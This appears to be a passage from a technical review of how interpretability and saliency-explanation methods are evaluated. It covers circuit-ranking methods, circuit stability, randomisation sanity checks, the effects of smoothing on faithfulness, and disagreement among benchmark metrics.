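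### Spectral circuit analysis

All the EAP methods need a matching corrupted prompt, and their results depend on how one constructs it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, avoid this by using the gradients of the weights. Their spectral circuit analysis (SCA) is therefore closer to the parameter explanations of Payne and colleagues than to EAP, although it varies only the prompts and keeps the weights fixed. It ranks attention heads and MLP weight matrices, not edges:

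1. Take 100 prompts for a task with five paraphrases each, and average the gradient of the loss over the paraphrases of each prompt.
2. Group the weights into blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP in each layer. In each block, use singular value decomposition to find the directions that best capture the 100 gradients, and keep enough of them to account for 95% of the total squared length.
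3. Score each head or matrix by its share of these directions per parameter, multiplied by how well the block's gradients agree across prompts.

The agreement in the last step is a relative of gradient-direction consistency. One scales each of the $N$ gradients to length 1, averages them and takes the length $R$ of the result. If $\bar{c}$ is the mean cosine between the gradients of two different prompts, then

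$$R^2 = \frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\bar{c}$$

With 100 prompts, $R$ is about 0.1 for unrelated gradients and 0.51 for a mean cosine of 0.25.

On GPT-2 small, SCA's rankings performed about as well as those of EAP and EAP-IG on the six tasks in the main comparison, which measures how quickly patching the top-ranked heads removes the behaviour. For IOI, the top ten heads from both SCA and EAP-IG all belong to a 26-head circuit found by hand. The comparison doesn't measure whether SCA's circuits from different sets of paraphrases overlap more than EAP's do.

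Zhang and colleagues also ranked the heads only by how well each head's own gradients agreed across prompts. On four of the six tasks, this ranking did no better than a random one over most of its length. Gradients that point the same way across prompts are therefore a poor sign of importance on their own. SCA uses agreement only as a factor shared by a whole block, so agreement can move all the heads of a layer up or down together but can't change their order within the layer. Running SCA without this factor would show whether it helps.

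Their diagnostics also show how much parameter gradients vary between paraphrases. For each weight, they averaged the signs of the gradients from five paraphrases and took the absolute value, which is 1 if all five signs agree, 0.6 if four do and 0.2 if only three do. Random signs would average 0.375. The actual averages ranged from 0.54 for a task about coloured objects to 0.76 for a version of subject–verb agreement, so a typical weight's gradient keeps its sign in most paraphrases but not all.

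### Circuit stability and generalisation

So far, variation has counted against a circuit. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses it as information about the model instead. A model that has learned one general procedure should use the same circuit for every version of a task. Sun keeps the importance scores of all edges, a "soft circuit", and so avoids the cutoff that makes edge sets unstable. Circuit stability is the expected rank correlation between the soft circuits $c_s$ and $c_{s'}$ of two randomly chosen subtasks:

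$$\text{Stability} = \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\right]$$

If the task can be divided into subtasks in several ways, the lowest value counts. A drawback of using every edge is that the many edges with almost no effect influence the correlation as much as the few important ones.

Sun divided addition problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and computed soft circuits for Gemma-2-2B. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number, although order doesn't affect a sum. Swapping the operands also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. This fits the idea that the model has not learned a single procedure for addition, but the evidence is correlational, because Sun did not change the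 circuits to test whether accuracy would change too.

More stability is not always better. Sun tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, by adding parentheses to logical expressions. In expressions that contain only "not", parentheses never change the answer, yet the model used significantly different circuits and its accuracy dropped by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer, and the circuits differed there too, but accuracy held up better. Different circuits therefore accompanied failure in one case and adequate performance in the other, and predicting which to expect requires knowing the task.

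Chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write out intermediate steps, significantly increased circuit stability in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on questions about sports. Sun reads this as preliminary evidence that such prompts encourage a model to reuse its circuits. But the five subtasks were random portions of the same dataset, so the correlation between them also depends on sampling error. If chain-of-thought prompts merely made edge scores less noisy, stability would rise even without more circuit reuse.

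## Does a good score mean that the explanation is right?

A good stability score does not show that an explanation is right, because an explanation that is the same for every input is perfectly stable and contains no information about the model. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) included such an explanation, Fake-CAM, in a comparison of methods. Fake-CAM is a 7 by 7 map with 0 in the top-left cell and 1 everywhere else, enlarged to the size of the image. Its local Lipschitz score was exactly 0, the best possible.

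Fake-CAM would also score perfectly on rerun and retraining consistency, because it uses neither random samples nor a network. It even came first on average drop, a faithfulness test that multiplies the image by the explanation and measures how much the network's confidence falls. Multiplying by a map of ones leaves the image almost unchanged, so the confidence hardly falls.

A constant explanation can be correct. For the linear model $f = 3x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 1$, the plain gradient is (3, −0.5) everywhere. The same vector would be an equally stable explanation of $f = x_1x_2$, but it would be wrong almost everywhere. The Lipschitz formula gives both explanations the same score because it compares explanations only with each other, so distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the explanation with the model.

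### Replacing the model with random numbers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses the parameter randomisation test to check whether an explanation depends on what a network has learned. If it does, randomising the network's weights should change the explanation. The test randomises the weights of the output layer, then also those of the layer below, and so on down to the input. After each step, it recomputes the explanation and compares it with the original. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

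The experiments used Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and small networks trained on MNIST's digits and Fashion-MNIST's clothes. The methods fell into three groups:

| Method | Effect of randomising the network |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changed substantially |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changed |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The order by absolute size largely survived, but the signed order did not |

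Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. Both produce sharp pictures of the object, but so does an edge detector, which uses no network.

A one-layer network shows how edges can appear in a gradient-based explanation without any learning. The network applies a single 3-by-3 filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout uniform areas but changes at edges, so the edges stand out even if the filter's weights are random.

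Gradient times input can produce a similar picture after the network is randomised because the input is a factor in the formula. Suppose the input is (10, 5, 1), the trained network's gradient is (2, −1, 3) and the randomised network's is (−1, 1.5, −2). The explanations are then (20, −5, 3) and (−10, 7.5, −2). Their rank correlation is 1 for absolute values and −1 for signed values.

This result is not clearly a failure. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, whatever the network, because the pixel doesn't change along the path. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so the maps for a trained and a random network must agree there. The result does show that nobody should judge these maps by eye.

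A companion test randomises the labels instead. It trains one network on the real labels and another on shuffled labels, until the second has memorised more than 95% of its training examples but does no better than chance on new images. The explanations from plain gradients and SmoothGrad differed substantially between the two networks. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a digit when applied to the second network, although that network had learned nothing general about digits.

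Zhou and colleagues call this sensitivity to randomisation "consistency". It is nearly the opposite of retraining consistency, which is higher when different models have similar explanations.

### What a pass is worth

A method that returns new random numbers every time would pass the randomisation test, because its maps from before and after the model's weights are randomised would have a correlation of about zero. Adding noise to any explanation therefore helps it pass.

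Binder and colleagues made this objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023). They also argue that randomising from the top down leaves more of the model intact than it seems to. Suppose one unit below the randomised layers has an activation of 100 and another has 1. If the random weights above them are of similar size, the first unit will probably still contribute far more to the output. A faithful explanation should therefore still partly resemble the original, and a method whose explanation changes completely may be the worse one. They conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods.

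*Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024), by Hedström and colleagues, proposes two fixes. The first averages the explanations over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The second measures how much the explanation's complexity rises when the whole network is randomized, instead of comparing maps. A constant map would show no such rise, and neither would a map of fresh random numbers, so both would fail this version of the test.

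A method can pass both the original randomisation test and a stability requirement without showing which pixels matter. For example, it could seed a random number generator with the network's parameters and return the resulting map for every input. The map would be perfectly stable and identical in every rerun, and randomising any layer would change it completely. Failing the randomisation test is a good reason not to use a method for debugging a model, but passing it is weak evidence in the method's favour.

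### Does smoothing make explanations less faithful?

If stability and faithfulness conflict, smoothing an explanation should make it less faithful. Yeh and colleagues, who introduced maximum sensitivity, proved a result in 2019 that points the other way. They measure faithfulness by infidelity, which checks whether the attributions predict how the output responds to a random change $I$ in the input:

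$$\text{Infidelity}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^{\top}e(x) - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

A lower maximum sensitivity counts as better. The smoothed explanation at $x$ is the average of $e(z)$ over points $z$ near $x$, and its maximum sensitivity can't exceed the average maximum sensitivity at those points. For example, if a small shift changes the explanation at each point by at most 0.5, it changes the average by at most 0.5.

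The result for infidelity is conditional. For any change $I$, the smoothed explanation predicts the average of the neighbours' predictions, and the squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error. So the smoothed explanation describes a blurred model, averaged over the neighbourhood, at least as well as the separate explanations describe the original model on average. The result applies to the original model at $x$ only if the model's response to $I$ varies little across the neighbourhood compared with the explanations' errors. Even then, the guarantee compares the smoothed explanation with the neighbourhood's average infidelity, which can be higher than the infidelity of the unsmoothed explanation at $x$.

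The function $f(x) = |x|$ at $x = 0.1$ shows why the condition matters. The gradient there is 1, but the average gradient over all points within 0.5 of $x$ is 0.2, because 60% of those points have a gradient of 1 and 40% have a gradient of −1.

| Change in the input | Infidelity of the plain gradient | Infidelity of the smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| +0.05 or −0.05 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| +1 or −1 | 1.62 | 0.82 |

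Smoothing makes the explanation worse for small changes and better for large ones, so whether it helps depends on the size of the changes the user cares about.

The experiments are mixed too. In Xu-Darme and colleagues' comparison, SmoothGrad had a better deletion score than the plain gradient (3.81 against 5.84, where lower is better). But keeping only the pixels that SmoothGrad rated as important raised the network's confidence for 45% of images, compared with 78% for the plain gradient. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 kinds of smoothing, using five noise distributions and adding the noise to the inputs, the parameters or both. On their randomisation score, where lower is better, the plain gradient got 0.0281 and ordinary SmoothGrad 0.0323. The differences are small and come without error estimates, but 14 of the 15 smoothed versions did worse than the plain gradient. Smoothing did help the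 maps to highlight the labelled object, with a localisation score of 0.704 for SmoothGrad against 0.641 for the plain gradient.

Smoothing does not even guarantee stability in practice. In Xu-Darme and colleagues' comparison, SmoothGrad had a Lipschitz score of 2.99, much worse than the plain gradient's 0.64. The theorem applies to the exact average, but they averaged gradients over only 10 noisy copies of each input. If they drew new noise for each map, two maps would differ because of sampling error however close their inputs were, and dividing by the small distance between the inputs would magnify that difference.

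A method can also do well or badly on both stability and faithfulness. In the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, expected gradients ranked near the top on both, while LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, ranked near the bottom on both for images. The two measures are most likely to conflict when a method gains stability by discarding information about the model, as deconvolution seems to do. Taking more samples raises stability without discarding that information.

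### Do the metrics agree with each other?

LATEC, a benchmark by Klein and colleagues, covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness and three measure complexity. The benchmark uses nine datasets of images, 3D volumes and point clouds, and three network architectures for each type of data, which gives 7,560 combinations.

One study tested whether metrics meant to measure the same property rank a method similarly. A method passed if its ranks varied significantly less across those metrics than random ranks would. Four methods on images, including gradient times input, passed in only about 27% of cases. Random ranks would pass about 10% of the time at the significance level used. The metrics agreed much better on some other methods, such as expected gradients.

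The robustness ranks for images show how much depends on the metric. Rank 1 is the most stable of the 17 methods.

| Method | Local Lipschitz | Maximum sensitivity | Relative input stability | Relative output stability | Relative representation stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Expected gradients | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | 7 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
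| KernelSHAP | 17 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Integrated gradients can rank first or twelfth, depending on which stability score an author reports. Averaging the ranks over all six robustness metrics does not solve this, because the three relative measures share a numerator and nearly always agree. Expected gradients has an average rank of 4.2 and integrated gradients 8.3. Counting the three relative measures as one removes most of that gap, changing the averages to 5.8 and 6.7.

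Faithfulness metrics disagree as well. One method for transformers, which combines attention with relevance propagation, ranked first on three of the 11 metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. Klein and colleagues found that no single dataset or architecture caused the disagreement. They recommend using many metrics and reporting the spread of the ranks along with the average. They also note that their benchmark only compares methods with one another, so the top-ranked method may still not be faithful.

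Xu-Darme and colleagues tested whether measures of different properties agree. They used seven established methods to explain a ResNet-50's outputs for 50 photographs, and correlated the methods' average scores. The Lipschitz measure had a mean rank correlation of 0.49 with six measures of correctness. The individual correlations ranged from 0.04 for deletion to 0.82 for two measures of how well the attributions predict the output for nearby images. Those two rank the seven methods identically, and counting them as one measure lowers the mean to 0.43. With only seven methods, a single correlation has to be above about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the study can't distinguish a moderate link from none.

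They also measured plausibility, here meaning how closely an explanation matched where people looked in the photograph. Plausibility was largely unrelated to the other properties. A dummy map with one bright spot in the centre matched people's gaze better than five of the seven methods, because photographers usually put the subject in the middle.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), by Hedström and colleagues, tests metrics with a framework called MetaQuantus. It assumes that a reliable metric should give similar results after a minor change to the input or the model, and clearly different results after a disruptive one. This test doesn't require correct explanations for comparison, but a metric can pass it without measuring the property it is named after.

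### Combining stability with sensitivity

Several researchers have tried to design a measure on which a constant explanation can't get the best score. Xu-Darme and colleagues propose local surrogate stability, which treats each explanation as a linear model of the network. For two nearby inputs $x$ and $x'$, it compares the two models' predictions at the midpoint between the inputs. Lower scores are better, and under random perturbations Fake-CAM scored 3.70, while the seven real methods scored 0.59 or less.

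Writing out the difference between the two predictions shows what the score actually measures:

$$D = \left|\frac{e(x) + e(x')}{2}\cdot(x' - x) - \big(f(x') - f(x)\big)\right|$$

The two explanations enter $D$ only as an average. If one attribution rises by 5 at $x$ and falls by 5 at $x'$, the explanations move further apart but $D$ stays the same. The score therefore measures whether the average explanation predicts the change in output, which is a form of faithfulness. This explains why it ranked the seven methods in the same order as the two measures based on nearby images. Fake-CAM is also detected partly because its values are large. An all-zero map would get a low score wherever the output hardly changes.

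Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, look at the explanations of all classes for a single image. They put these into a matrix with one row per input feature and one column per class, and scale each column to add up to 1. The matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ say how strongly it can amplify a vector in different directions. A large $\sigma_1$ means that the explanations contain large positive and negative values that cancel, which is typical of noise. If only $\sigma_1$ is above zero, all classes have the same explanation. Maeß and colleagues therefore define

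$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}$$

and multiply the two to get a combined score. Here "stability" has yet another meaning, since nothing perturbs the input. Two features and two classes are enough for an example:

| Explanations of the two classes | Stability | Sensitivity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
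| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (3, −2) and (−2, 3) | 0.2 | 5.10 | 1.02 |

The combined score prefers the second case, in which each class has its own feature and there is no noise.

In experiments on ImageNet and MNIST, more SmoothGrad noise raised stability and lowered sensitivity. A parameter of layer-wise relevance propagation that favours positive contributions had the same effect. Most of this apparent conflict follows from the definitions of the two measures. The highest median combined score for any method was 1.31, and the score can never be below 1, so the product of stability and sensitivity was nearly constant. When one doubled, the other had to fall by about half.

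The best amount of smoothing also depended on the metric. For SmoothGrad on ImageNet, the best noise level was 0.32 by the combined score, 0.1 by pixel flipping and 0.03 by entropy. Maeß and colleagues therefore advise caution in drawing general conclusions from any one evaluation.

A constant explanation can also do well on this score. Suppose a method assigns each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own block of about 150 input values and returns the same blocks for every image. All the singular values are then equal and as small as they can be, which gives the best possible stability and a combined score of about 32. The calculation doesn't include any comparison with the model's behaviour, so the score can't show that the explanations are arbitrary.

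Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, does use the model. The idea is that the features that matter most to the prediction should also matter most to the explanation. The procedure divides an image into patches of about 50 pixels and hides random sets of them, 5,000 times per image. After each mask, it records the change in confidence $\Delta P_i$ and the rank correlation $\rho_i$ between the old and new explanations. Each patch $k$ then gets two sums over the masks, with $M_{ik}$ equal to 1 if mask $i$ keeps the patch and 0 if it hides it:

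$$S_k^{\text{prediction}} = \sum_i (1 - \Delta P_i)\,M_{ik}, \qquad S_k^{\text{explanation}} = \sum_i \rho_i\,M_{ik}$$

Sensitivity Consistency is the rank correlation between the two sets of sums. On MNIST, it averaged above 0.6 for every method except Grad-CAM. On CIFAR-10, DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a baseline, scored highest, at 0.351. Layer-wise relevance propagation fell from 0.609 on MNIST to −0.012 on CIFAR-10, no better than random explanations.

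Tan applies the same procedure to parameters by setting random groups of a layer's weights to zero. On the MNIST network, integrated gradients had the highest average, at 0.32, followed by guided backpropagation at 0.29. The second result is surprising because guided backpropagation hardly changes when the parameters are randomized. Both findings can hold because a rank correlation depends on which weights change the explanation most, not on how large the changes are. On CIFAR-10, the best average was only a little above 0.1.

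The linear model's gradient never changes, so $\rho_i$ is always 1 and $S_k^{\text{explanation}}$ only counts how often the masks happened to keep patch $k$. The method therefore has no sensitivity to measure, even though the explanation is correct. The same counts also enter $S_k^{\text{prediction}}$, so if the masks barely affect the prediction, the two sums can correlate just because they share these counts. Dividing each sum by the number of masks that kept the patch would fix this.

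Tan also asked 21 people to rate explanations of a vision transformer's predictions on ImageNet. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM got relatively high ratings and also did best on Sensitivity Consistency. This is limited support for the measure, because the participants could only judge how plausible the explanations looked. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation highlights the water, and people may well give it a low rating.

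### What instability can prove

Defenders of stability have a stronger case when they use it to reject explanations. Suppose two SmoothGrad runs on the same image and model return $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the exact average is $t$. The triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert e_1 - e_2\rVert \leq \lVert e_1 - t\rVert + \lVert e_2 - t\rVert$$

so at least one of the two runs is wrong by half the distance between them or more. If they differ by 0.32 at one pixel, for example, one of them is off by at least 0.16 there.

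If another random seed would give a conflicting explanation, a user who sees only one run can't tell whether that run is accurate. The explanation therefore can't justify rejecting a loan application or changing a network, even if it happens to be right. Agreement between runs doesn't show that an explanation is right, because two runs can agree perfectly and share the same large error.

The argument is weaker when the input changes, because the correct explanation may change too. If the correct explanation changes by $m$ and the two computed explanations differ by $d$, at least one of them must be wrong by at least $(d - m)/2$, which is informative only when $m$ is known to be small. Maeß and colleagues argue that an explanation should ignore very local variations in the model, such as shattered gradients. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what happens when an object disappears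 from a photograph, but someone looking for the smallest change that would fool the network needs an explanation that shows those variations.
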